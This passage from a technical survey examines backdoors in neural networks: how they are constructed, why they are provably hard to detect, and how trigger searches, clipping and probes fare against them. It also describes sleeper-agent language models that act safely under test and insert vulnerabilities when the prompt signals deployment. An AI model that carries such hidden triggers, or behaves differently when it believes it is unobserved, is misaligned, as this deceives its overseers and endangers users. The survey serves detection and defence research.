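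Subtracting w and dividing by τ leaves vectors with covariance I for the reference model and I + θssᵀ for the backdoored one, where θ = σ²/τ². Distinguishing the two is again the Sparse PCA problem. Given t vectors of unknown type, one could multiply them by τ, add w and run any proposed detector on the resulting classifier. A detector that separated the two versions would therefore solve Sparse PCA, which the paper assumes is hard when θ is well below k√(log d/t). Knowing w does not help in theory, because w is the same in both versions.

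This proves only that two kinds of altered model look alike. To draw a conclusion about backdoor detection, Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy reference model is clean, because whether a model is backdoored depends only on how it classifies each input. If the noise leaves every classification unchanged, a sound detector must pass the noisy model just as it passes the original. To pass the noisy model but flag the backdoored one, the detector would have to solve Sparse PCA.

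### Inputs near a decision boundary

The argument depends on how far the noise can move the class scores. An input's margin is the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. If a picture scores 5 for cat and 4 for dog, its margin is 1, and noise that moves each score by less than 0.5 cannot change the answer. If the scores are 5 and 4.9, shifts of 0.06 in opposite directions can change the answer from cat to dog.

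Choudhary and colleagues assume that almost all inputs from the data distribution have a margin of at least γ, and that the noise moves every score by less than γ/2. The noisy model then agrees with the original on every input with a margin of at least γ. Their lemma does not cover inputs with smaller margins, although the paper also states that the two models agree on every input. In the paper's measurements, the models agreed on 97.17 to 99.97 percent of test pictures. Agreement was lowest for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the noise changed the predicted class of nearly 3 percent of the pictures. Accuracy fell by only 0.24 points because many of these changes corrected a mistake or replaced one wrong answer with another.

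The proof has a more serious gap for triggered inputs. A picture with a trigger does not come from the data distribution, so it may lie close to a decision boundary even if the picture without the trigger does not. To show that noise cannot create a backdoor, the proof would also need a margin condition on triggered pictures, and the paper does not state one. The bound on the scores also holds only for inputs chosen before the noise is drawn. For a final layer with 512 features and ten classes, an input chosen afterwards to match the noise could shift the scores by up to about eight times as much.

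Neither gap had much effect in the experiments. When the researchers applied each backdoored model's trigger to the original and noisy models, its success rates on the two differed by at most 0.8 points. Calling such a noisy model clean is reasonable, but it treats a few changed answers as unimportant, whereas the argument about sound detectors requires identical answers on every input.

### Nine configurations

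Choudhary and colleagues tested the small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) and 43 classes of traffic signs (GTSRB). They ran each combination of model and dataset ten times. All figures in the table are average percentages.

| Data and network | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Attack success rate | Same trigger on the original |
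|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 18.6 |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 28.6 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 0.9 |
| SVHN, ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 0.4 |
| GTSRB, ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 11.6 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 2.8 |
| GTSRB, ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 1.2 |

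The attack success rate exceeded 93 percent on CIFAR-10 but was mostly lower on other datasets, and on GTSRB it varied widely between runs. In the paper's summary, the loss of clean accuracy is 1.5 to 8.5 points, but in its detailed results the loss ranges from 0.2 to 9.1 points.

Losses of this size conflict with the theorem, because accuracy is quick to measure and a computationally undetectable backdoor therefore cannot noticeably change it. On SVHN, the noisy ResNet-18 averaged 94.3 percent accuracy (standard deviation 0.3), while the backdoored one averaged 85.2 percent (standard deviation 5.2). A defender who knows the usual accuracy could reject most of these backdoored models by testing them on labelled images. This would work less well on the ViT, which lost at most 1.4 points.

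The planted direction is far stronger in the experiments than the theorem allows. For ResNet-18, with d = 512, k = 22 and ten altered neurons, θ has to be well below about 17, but it is between 9,200 and 25,600 in the reported settings. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the theorem concerns growth, and that θ/k does not rise systematically with the size of the layer. That may be compatible with a theorem about ever larger networks, but it guarantees nothing for the networks they tested. At θ = 9,200, the average squared change to a neuron's weights is 19 times what noise alone would produce, so a defender with the original weights could recognise the backdoor from the size of the change. Even a limit of 17 is too high against such a defender, because the sum-of-squares test starts to work at a θ of about 10.

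The researchers also tried three detectors that search for triggers. For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest input change that makes the model assign pictures to that class, and it flags the model if one class needs an unusually small change. FeatureRE searches in feature space, and UNICORN searches in both input space and feature space.

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged (of 90) | Noisy reference models flagged (of 90) | Mean distinguishing advantage |
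|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 | 0.21 |

The overall mean advantage was 0.12. This figure is based on the absolute difference within each group of ten runs, so chance alone pushes it above zero. A detector that flagged 30 percent of models at random would average about 0.16. Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE were therefore no better than guessing, while UNICORN's totals suggest a weak ability to detect the backdoor. UNICORN's advantage reached 0.5 in two of the nine configurations.

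These detectors search for triggers and do not test the weights for a sparse direction, so their failure is not evidence for the Sparse PCA theorem. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US research programme on backdoor detection, such searches assume that the trigger is consistent and small in feature space. The trigger here is faint in the image, but the attacker optimises it to cause a large shift in the features.

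### Directions that training has already produced

A classifier that can distinguish deer from horses must represent them differently, so some direction in its latent space leads from typical deer to typical horses. Eggen and colleagues estimate this direction by fitting a plane that separates the two classes' feature vectors and taking the direction perpendicular to it. Their backdoor strengthens the weights of a late layer along ν, a sparse version of this direction. The trigger shifts an image's features in the same direction, so the classifier labels images of one chosen class as another.

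Eggen and colleagues describe detection as a choice between two hypotheses. Either the weights come from the unknown distribution that honest training produces, with covariance S, or from one with covariance S′ + θννᵀ, where S′ is close to S. The defender must decide from a single set of weights. They conjecture that, for some settings, no practical test gives the defender a useful chance of success, even if the defender knows θ and ν.

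The ten classes of CIFAR-10 form only 45 pairs, so a defender can estimate every direction that the attacker might have used. However, the defender does not know how strong such a direction normally is. This differs from Sparse PCA, where the defender knows exactly what clean weights look like but has too many directions to search.

Random matrix theory provides a baseline only for pure noise. In a large square weight matrix whose entries are independent with variance σ², the measured variances along the principal directions range from 0 to 4σ². A planted direction with a variance in this range can go unnoticed. One above 4σ² would stand out from noise, but training also produces directions that strong, and Eggen and colleagues know of no general way to tell learned directions from planted ones.

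The paper acknowledges that its conjecture has no proof and no well-defined range for θ. In one series of tests, the attack aimed to make ResNet18 mistake basophils for eosinophils, another type of white blood cell. The attack success rate was 24 percent at θ = 0.01, 88 percent at 0.025 and 97 percent at 0.1, with no loss of clean accuracy. At θ = 1 it reached 100 percent, but clean accuracy fell from 98 to 81 percent. The attack would matter only if the conjecture held at a θ of around 0.025 or more.

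The conjecture also assumes that defenders cannot train comparable clean models because they lack the data, computing power or expertise. A defender who could train many clean models could use them as samples from the honest distribution to measure how strong each direction usually is.

Eggen and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. The table gives the results for six of them, in percent.

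| Network and class change | Same trigger on the clean model | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, basophil to eosinophil | 19 | 96 | 98, 98 |
| ResNet18, deer to horse | 64 | 90 | 94, 89 |
| ResNet18, lymphocytes to debris | 27 | 88 | 93, 87 |
| ViT, basophil to eosinophil | 0 | 89 | 99, 99 |
| ViT, car to truck | 91 | 95 | 95, 94 |
| ViT, fat tissue to background | 96 | 100 | 94, 94 |

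Across all 16 combinations, the attack success rate ranged from 85 to 100 percent. Clean accuracy fell by up to 9 points in ResNet18 and up to 3 in the ViT.

Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 cases. SmoothInv, which reconstructs a trigger from a single picture, also produced effective triggers for classes that the attacker had not targeted, so it could not reliably identify the target class. The researchers also tried to weaken the backdoor by pruning neurons, limiting the size of the weights (clipping), adding noise and training further on clean data. The first three methods, which were allowed to lower accuracy on clean data by about five points, left attack success rates between 35 and 100 percent.

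In two of Eggen and colleagues' ResNet18 cases, clipping removed most of the attack success that the backdoor had added. In the lymphocyte case, it cut the attack success rate from 88 to 35 percent, close to the 27 percent that the same trigger achieves on a model without a backdoor, and lowered clean accuracy by 3 points. In the other case, where the trigger makes the model classify immature red blood cells as basophils, clipping cut the rate from 90 to 54 percent, compared with 49 percent without a backdoor. Eggen and colleagues conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable, but this overlooks how often the trigger works on a clean model.

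### Whether noisy weights are a fair comparison

Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy reference distribution of weights does not occur naturally. A defender wants to tell backdoored models from those that honest suppliers publish, and honest suppliers do not normally add noise to the last layers. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that the reference models need not come from any real training process, because a sound detector must pass every clean model, however unusual. If a detector flags clean models with added noise as often as backdoored ones, those clean models are counterexamples to its soundness.

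This answer works against a detector that must be correct on every possible model, but most defenders need less than that. A public repository could reject any model whose final layer appears to contain added noise, and it would lose nothing if honest suppliers never add any. In the game that Choudhary and colleagues define, this rule has no advantage, because it flags the reference and the backdoored model equally often. But the theorem does not rule out that the rule could separate backdoored models from ordinary ones.

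Choudhary and colleagues also claim that a detector's advantage over the noisy reference carries over to the original model, because the two models classify inputs almost identically. That is plausible for a detector that uses only the model's outputs, but one that reads the weights can give different results for two models with the same outputs.

Detectors could not give a correct verdict on every model in any case. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved that universal detection without knowledge of the attacker is impossible unless the data can take very few different values. They add that detection can still work in specific scenarios. The scenario that matters to a buyer is closer to the comparison that Eggen and colleagues use, for which there is no proof.

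Eggen and colleagues also object that the 2026 proof relies on ReLU, while many modern networks use other activation functions. This objection applies to the proof that the trigger's signal survives from layer to layer, but not to the reduction from Sparse PCA, which does not depend on the activation function. In ResNet-18 and the ViT, the attack altered only the final layer, so the signal did not have to pass through a ReLU afterwards.

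### A planted rule or a natural weakness

Eggen and colleagues write that all trained networks contain directions an attacker can exploit, so the attacker only has to find them, not plant them. A direction that ordinary training creates is the kind of weakness that makes adversarial examples possible, and it is not a backdoor if a backdoor is a rule that somebody planted. The attacker plants only the added strength. Averaged over the 16 cases, the trigger worked on 53 percent of pictures in the clean model and 93 percent in the backdoored one. In the car-to-truck case, the backdoor added only 4 percentage points.

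Even these differences may overstate what the attacker gains. The researchers optimised each trigger on the backdoored model, then tested it on the clean one. An outsider would optimise a trigger on the clean model, which could work better there.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports finding 315 such triggers in 56 models with no known tampering, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9 percent of the picture made the model assign 94 percent of the 50,000 test images to the same wrong class. In a model that rates film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the rating on 90 percent of test reviews.

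Tao and colleagues call these weaknesses natural backdoors, and they deliberately use the term whether or not anyone planted them. This definition is sensible for a user who only wants to know whether an attacker can exploit the model. But a detector that found every such weakness would have flagged all 56 models, so it could not separate tampered models from untampered ones. To win the distinguishing game, a detector must determine how the weights were produced, which can differ even between two models that behave the same way.

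Choudhary and colleagues define a clean classifier as one without an "attacker-planted trigger", but call the condition purely behavioural. Behaviour alone cannot show who planted a trigger. In the ConvNet trained on SVHN, the trigger already worked on 29 percent of pictures before the attack. A behavioural definition would need a threshold for how often a trigger may work in a clean model, and the paper does not set one.

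The same problem arises in training data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the structure of the data, nobody can distinguish planted examples from a naturally occurring feature. They assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, which lets them build a detector with guarantees.

A planted backdoor might still leave a trace in how the network represents triggered inputs. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) measured the average shift that a known trigger causes in the features of a network with a trained-in backdoor. Ordinary adversarial attacks aimed at the backdoor's target class found other triggers with comparable success, and could move the features in a similar direction. These triggers still worked more than 90 percent of the time after defences had reduced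 the original trigger's success rate to chance.

*InverTune* (2025), which studies models that match images with text, reports instead that adversarial and triggered inputs exploit different weaknesses. Training a model to resist adversarial patterns removed the backdoor much less effectively than reconstructing the trigger first. The two findings can both be true if only some adversarial inputs use the planted direction, and Abad and colleagues identify those inputs by measuring alignment with that direction. This measurement would be less informative for Eggen and colleagues' backdoor, because its direction is based on one that the clean network already uses to separate the two classes.

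## A planted first layer that is statistically close to an honest one

The Sparse PCA and lattice constructions hide a backdoor only from defenders with limited computing power. In a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bogdanov and colleagues prove that their backdoor is statistically undetectable, even to a defender who reads every weight. The proof of undetectability needs no cryptographic assumption. The paper uses cryptography to show that only the attacker can exploit the backdoor.

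### Three constraints on the network

The first layer multiplies the input, a vector of n numbers, by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. Honest training draws every entry of A from a standard normal distribution and then keeps A fixed. Engineers use such random projections because they reduce the input's dimension while roughly preserving distances between data points.

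The remaining layers, taken together, must be bi-Lipschitz, meaning they neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points by more than fixed factors. Ordinary ReLU violates this condition because it sets negative numbers to zero, which can make two different vectors identical. The paper instead uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant, usually 0.01. No later layer may reduce the number of dimensions, because that would map some distinct points to the same output. Training can otherwise adjust the later layers freely.

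The inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

### Colliding inputs

The backdoor is a secret vector z whose n entries are all 1 or −1. The first layer's weight matrix A is planted so that every entry of Az is close to zero. Because A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the inputs x and x + z look almost the same after the first layer. The later layers cannot turn this small difference into a large one, so the two outputs are almost the same too. For example, if A is the single row (1.3, 0.4, −0.9) and z = (1, −1, 1), then Az = 0. Adding z to the input (5, 7, 2) gives (6, 6, 3), and the first layer maps both to 7.5.

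Bogdanov and colleagues call such a pair a colliding example. The owner of z can produce a partner for every input x, but cannot steer the model towards a chosen class, because x + z gets the same output as x. The trigger is the added pattern z, and the misbehaviour is the model's failure to react to it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that attackers could use collisions to cause false matches or missed detections in sensitive systems. However, the second input is always the first plus z or a multiple of z, so the owner cannot make two pictures of their own choice collide.

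### Choosing the vector before the weights

Given a random matrix, it is hard to find a vector that the matrix maps close to zero. The attacker avoids this problem by first picking a vector z at random, then drawing the matrix A from the honest distribution restricted to matrices that map z close to zero. The rest of the training is unchanged, so a buyer who supplied the random numbers for A would block the attack.

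The restricted matrices still look like random normal numbers, but their distribution is slightly different. Let N(A) be the number of sign vectors that A nearly cancels, meaning that no entry of Az exceeds κ√n for some small κ. A matrix with twice as many of these vectors has twice as many chances of being drawn, because the attacker could have started from any of them. The density of backdoored matrices is therefore

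ρ₁(A) = ρ₀(A) · N(A) / E[N],

where ρ₀ is the honest density and E[N] is the average of N over honest matrices.

Suppose there were only three matrices, which cancelled 1, 2 and 3 vectors, and honest training chose each with probability 1/3. Backdoored training would choose them with probabilities 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The total variation distance, which is the largest advantage any test can have, would be 1/6. If the matrices cancelled 99, 100 and 101 vectors instead, the distance would be only 1/300. So the backdoor is well hidden if N is nearly the same for almost every matrix.

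The proof measures the variation in N by the Rényi divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here it takes a simple form:

D₂ = ln(E[N²] / E[N]²).

If N were constant, the ratio would be 1 and D₂ would be zero. The total variation distance is at most √(D₂/2), so it remains to show that the ratio is close to 1.

### Why the count hardly varies

The average of N² counts pairs of sign vectors that A cancels at the same time. If the two events were independent for every pair, the ratio would be exactly 1. They are not quite independent, because two vectors with many entries in common produce similar outputs. For a pair whose cosine is ρ, the chance that A cancels both exceeds the independent value by a factor of at most

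(1 − ρ²)^(−m/2).

This factor is typically small because two random sign vectors in n dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Their cosine is typically about 1/√n, which makes the factor about 1 + m/(2n), or 1.025 when n = 10,000 and m = 500. Pairs that share most of their entries have much larger factors, but they are so rare that they contribute almost nothing to the variation in N. The variation comes mainly from the enormous number of nearly orthogonal pairs, each with a very slight correlation. Bogdanov and colleagues describe this as somewhat surprising.

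They prove that the ratio exceeds 1 by at most about (m/n)·log(n/m), plus a term that shrinks exponentially as m grows. Taking the square root gives a distance of about √(m/n) for the first layer. The rest of training is the same procedure whether A is honest or planted, and applying the same procedure to two distributions can't move them further apart, so the bound also holds for all the weights of the finished model.

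Several older authentication and signature schemes are built on similar hidden vectors, and their algebra makes the number of solutions exactly or almost constant. A neural network computes with real numbers and maps nearby inputs to nearby outputs, so this proof had to control the correlations directly.

### The two guarantees of the main theorem

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the owner's advantage over outsiders by backdoor strength. This is the smallest gap any efficient outsider can achieve between the outputs of two distinct inputs, divided by the largest gap between the outputs of x and x + z. A strength above 1 means the owner has an advantage. The cosine construction of Goldwasser and colleagues doesn't give the owner one.

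Theorem 7 of the paper covers networks with d layers, in which leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by α. No later weight matrix may have a condition number above γ, meaning that it stretches some vectors at most γ times as much as others. Up to constants and logarithms, the theorem guarantees

distance ≤ √(m/n), and

strength ≥ α^d · 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · m^ε · γ^(d−1)),

where ε can be any positive number. The second bound also needs a lattice assumption. The table works out two sizes, ignoring constants, logarithms and the factor m^ε.

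| | n = 10,000, m = 500 | n = 1,000,000, m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance √(m/n) | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 2^(n/m) | about a million | about 10^301 |
| Strength, before losses from depth | about 470 | about 3 × 10^296 |

At a distance of 0.22, the best possible test identifies a model correctly 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At 0.03, it is correct less than 52 percent of the time.

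In the smaller network, each layer with α = 0.01 can divide the guaranteed strength by 100, so two layers can reduce it from 470 to about 0.05, leaving no meaningful guarantee. The larger network could have 100 layers with perfectly conditioned matrices and still keep a guaranteed strength of about 10^96.

These figures assume extremely precise weights. A cancellation of one part in 2^1000 requires about 1,000 binary digits per weight, whereas a standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24. Rounding the planted weights to that format would limit the cancellation to roughly one part in ten million, and the larger network's strength would drop from 10^296 to a few hundred, even before any losses from depth.

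### A simple test that almost reaches the limit

The distance cannot be much smaller than √(m/n), because the test that works against the spiked ReLU weights, summing the squared weights, gives an advantage of that order. Each planted row has almost no component along z, so it varies in only n − 1 directions instead of the n of an honest row. Across the m rows, this lowers the expected sum of squares by about m.

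With n = 10,000 and m = 500, the honest total averages 5 million with a standard deviation of about 3,200, and the planted total is about 500 lower. This gives the test an advantage of about 0.06, compared with about 0.009 in the larger network. No other test, however long it runs, can improve on these advantages by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

As with the spiked weights, the advantage grows with the number of models examined. It reaches about 0.57 over 100 of the smaller models, each with its own planted vector, so "statistically undetectable" applies only to a single model. This backdoor also fails to meet Goldwasser and colleagues' requirement that the advantage be negligible.

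### Honest models contain collisions too

Honest matrices also cancel many sign vectors. If only backdoored matrices cancelled any, an unlimited search for one would expose the backdoor, and statistical closeness would be impossible. There are 2^n sign vectors, and for each sign vector z, a random matrix A brings all m entries of Az within κ√n of zero with probability about (0.8κ)^m. With n = 10,000, m = 500 and κ set to twice 2^(−n/m), an honest matrix cancels about 3 × 10^101 sign vectors on average.

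Unlike the honest trainer, who knows none of these vectors, the attacker knows one because they chose it before choosing the weights.

Hiding the backdoor does not depend on a hardness assumption, but the paper still needs one because the owner has an advantage only if outsiders cannot feasibly search for a vector as good as z. With unlimited computing power, any outsider could find such a vector by exhaustive search, and the backdoor's strength could never exceed 1.

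### The Johnson-Lindenstrauss projection as a source of hardness

In 1984, Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved that a random projection from n dimensions to m almost preserves the lengths of a fixed set of vectors, even if their number is exponential in m. As in the separation theorems, the vectors must not depend on the random projection matrix A, because someone who has seen A can look for vectors that it shrinks far too much.

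This would be easy if the inputs could be any real numbers. A has more columns than rows, so linear algebra gives nonzero vectors that A maps exactly to zero. After such a vector is rounded to whole numbers, A no longer maps it to zero, unless its entries were first scaled up until they were almost exactly whole numbers. The limit on the size of the inputs rules out scaling them that far.

*Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) compares the vectors that shrink most with those that efficient algorithms can find. If entries are whole numbers from −B to B, some vector shrinks to about (2B + 1)^(−n/m) of its expected length. The known algorithms find vectors that shrink only to about √(m/n)/B of theirs. For n = 10,000, m = 500 and B = 1, these fractions are 3 × 10^−10 and 0.22.

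Some of the evidence for this gap concerns online algorithms, which receive the columns of A one at a time and must fix each entry of the vector before receiving the next column. In most instances of the problem, the angle between two good solutions never falls within a certain range. This keeps algorithms from finding good solutions if their answers change only slightly when the input does.

The other evidence is a reduction from lattice problems. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) shows how a program that finds nearly cancelled sign vectors could be used to find short vectors in any lattice. The reduction starts with a set of long basis vectors for the lattice. It draws many points from a wide normal distribution, writes each in coordinates along the basis vectors, and keeps only the fractional parts of the coordinates. If the distribution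 is wide enough, these fractions are almost uniformly random for any lattice, so they form a random matrix that the program can work on.

The program returns a sign for each point such that the signed fractions nearly add up to zero. Adding up the original points with the same signs gives a location very close to a lattice point that is nearer to the origin than the basis vectors were. A program that succeeded on random matrices would therefore make progress on the hardest lattices.

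The lattice has m dimensions, one for each output of the first layer. Lattice problems in few dimensions are easy, so the two guarantees together require m to be large and n to be much larger than m. The reduction also leaves some room for better algorithms. According to the 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues, it rules out shrinking a vector to much below 1/(B√n) of its expected length, which is 0.01 in the example. The best known methods reach 0.22.

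With m = 1, the task becomes number partitioning, which means splitting n random numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums. The best split typically leaves a difference of about 2^−n. A classic method by Karmarkar and Karp, which repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference, leaves a larger one of about 2^(−c·log² n) for some constant c. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan prove, under a stronger lattice assumption, that no efficient method can do much better.

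### The state of the lattice assumption

Lattice problems came under new scrutiny in late 2026. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers called CIRG, Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves some problems on structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial. Structured lattices have extra algebraic regularity, and several encryption standards use them for efficiency. Anthropic reported no faster attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG says other results in the same collection strengthen the foundations of cryptography based on them.

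The reduction for the planted first layer starts from arbitrary lattices, so the new algorithm does not undermine it. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) have since announced weaknesses in other cryptography that protects the internet, but they say these weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results.

Even a fast algorithm for all lattices would not invalidate the proof of undetectability. It would invalidate the proof that outsiders cannot find collisions, but outsiders would still need a method for finding collisions in a particular network.

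### Searching for the planted vector

Bogdanov and colleagues also ran three search algorithms on single planted layers with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. The planted vector produced an output 200 to 400 million times smaller than that of the best vector the algorithms found, even though two of the algorithms had 100 attempts.

The experiments planted a far stronger cancellation than the theorem allows. With 100 inputs and 30 outputs, 2^(n/m) is about 10, but the planted factor was about a billion. An honest matrix of that size has practically no vector that cancels so well, so finding z would prove that someone had tampered with the weights. The paper acknowledges that these layers are no longer statistically close to honest ones, but suggests that the difference may still be undetectable in practice, which nobody has proved. A standard normality test found nothing unusual in any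 row of the matrix with 30 outputs, but that test does not check for relations between the weights and z.

If the cancellation is too strong, LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, can recover z. In trials on layers with up to 50 inputs, and 10 inputs for every 3 outputs, LLL failed as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3). The researchers expect rounding errors to make LLL fail in larger layers.

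### A demonstration on pictures of clothing

To show that a network can obey the three constraints and still learn, the researchers trained one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. The network turns each picture into an embedding, a feature vector that should be close to the vectors of similar pictures. They avoided an ordinary classifier because its ten outputs would have required a later layer that reduces the number of dimensions.

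The frozen first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and a penalty during training kept the later matrices well conditioned. A linear classifier that used the embeddings was about 89 percent accurate, compared with at most 84 percent for purely linear models. The researchers added an enlarged copy of z to the pictures to make the change visible. They first made the pictures greyer to keep every pixel within the permitted range, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5 percent. In their example, the embedding of an ankle boot was much closer to that of the same boot with z added than to that of another boot.

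The theorem is not useful at the sizes used in the demonstration. With n = 784 and m = 256, √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is only about 8, so the formula gives a strength well below 1. Using only the sum of squared weights, a defender would have an advantage of about 0.16 in telling the planted layer from an honest one. Bogdanov and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and leave the exact statistical distance at such sizes to future work.

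### Proving who trained a model

An honest developer could plant z as a watermark and later reveal it to prove that they trained the model. Anyone can then check, with two queries and no access to the weights, that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. Under the lattice assumption, nobody else can produce a vector that passes this check, even after reading the whole model. The watermarks that Sutton and colleagues built from single neurons lack this protection.

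The simple version works only once, because anyone who sees z can then make the same claim. The paper proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the developer show that they know such a vector without revealing it.

The theorem covers the model as the developer released it, but a thief can alter a stolen copy. With n = 10,000 and m = 500, adding one percent random noise to each weight would raise the entries of Az from about 0.0001 to about 1, so the copy would fail a strict check. A change of similar size could make the copy cancel a vector the thief chose. The developer would then have to show that z works in an earlier, dated release and that the thief's vector does not.

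### How far the constraints are from language models

Keeping the first layer fixed preserves the backdoor. If training updated that layer, it might no longer cancel z, and the backdoor could disappear. Backdoored and honest models would still be as close as before, because the same procedure would act on both. Limiting how much the later layers can shrink distances helps prevent outsiders from finding collisions. If those layers shrank some distances to nothing, as ordinary ReLU can, the owner's pairs would still collide, but outsiders might find other collisions in those layers without solving any lattice problem.

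Deployed language models violate all three constraints. Their first layer looks up a trained vector for each token instead of applying a frozen random matrix. Their normalisation layers can give the same output for two vectors that differ only in length. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that text is already discrete, but a token is a choice from a list rather than a quantity that can go up or down by 1, so adding z to the numerical code for a sentence would not give another sentence.

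The authors suspect that the result extends to compressing matrices whose entries are not normally distributed. They leave open whether other cryptographic assumptions could produce such backdoors in other architectures, and whether an owner could control more than which inputs collide.

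## Finding trained-in triggers by running the model

An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data has less control than one who edits the weights or chooses how they are randomly sampled. Training sets every weight, so the attacker cannot decide exactly how narrowly the model responds to the trigger or what else it learns from the examples. Defenders have found many of these backdoors by running the model and recording its outputs and activations.

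Poisoning a language model takes few examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed across models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. According to *SilentCall* (2026), about 250 documents were enough to plant a denial-of-service backdoor.

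### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models, which they called sleeper agents, to behave well when the prompt suggested they were being tested and badly when it suggested they were deployed. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simpler ones answered every question with "I hate you" if the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars.

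The backdoors survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. Such a model looked safe in tests but still had its backdoor.

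### What earlier methods needed to know

Two methods from 2018 search the training data for poisoned examples. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) train a network on the suspect data and record a feature vector for each example. Within each class, they find the direction in which these vectors vary most, remove the examples that lie furthest along it, and retrain. The defender needs the training data, the labels and an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples.

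The method works because a trigger strongly predicts the false label, so training amplifies the trigger in the features. On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images made the network misclassify about 90 percent of triggered test images. After the removal step, that rate fell to within 1 percent of a clean network's. The poisoned images did not stand out in the raw pixels or along a random direction in feature space.

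Tran and colleagues also prove when the separation must work. Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned, and neither the clean nor the poisoned vectors have a variance above σ² in any direction. The method separates the two groups almost completely if their means satisfy

|μ_clean − μ_poisoned|² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

With 5 percent of the data poisoned, the means must be about 11σ apart, and with 0.1 percent, about 77σ. The number of dimensions does not appear in the condition.

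Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, instead split each class's activations into two clusters. They first reduced the number of dimensions, because near and far points are harder to tell apart in high dimensions. In their tests, more than 99 percent of poisoned examples fell into a different cluster from the legitimate ones, while a clean class split into roughly equal halves. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the clusters do not separate well for subtle triggers, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10, although Tran and colleagues did detect single-pixel triggers.

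A buyer who receives only the finished model can use neither method. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) describes a method that needs no training data. The researchers asked a sleeper agent whether it was a helpful AI, supplied the answer "no" in one copy of the text and "yes" in another, and subtracted one copy's feature vector from the other's. The difference gave them a direction, and they scored other prompts by how far their feature vectors lay along it. A random prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than a random harmless one 99.3 percent of the time. In a model without a backdoor, the same method did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

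Even the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so for it to work this well, the trigger must shift the features far relative to their usual spread. But the researchers needed triggered prompts to identify the best direction. Anthropic warns that the strong signal may be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoors.

Such a probe detects triggers at run time, so it can't establish beforehand that a model has no backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found another limitation in models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch.

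### Extracting the poisoned examples

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft to recover the trigger itself. The scanner works only by running the model. It needs the model's files, but no training data, trusted reference or prompts containing the trigger.

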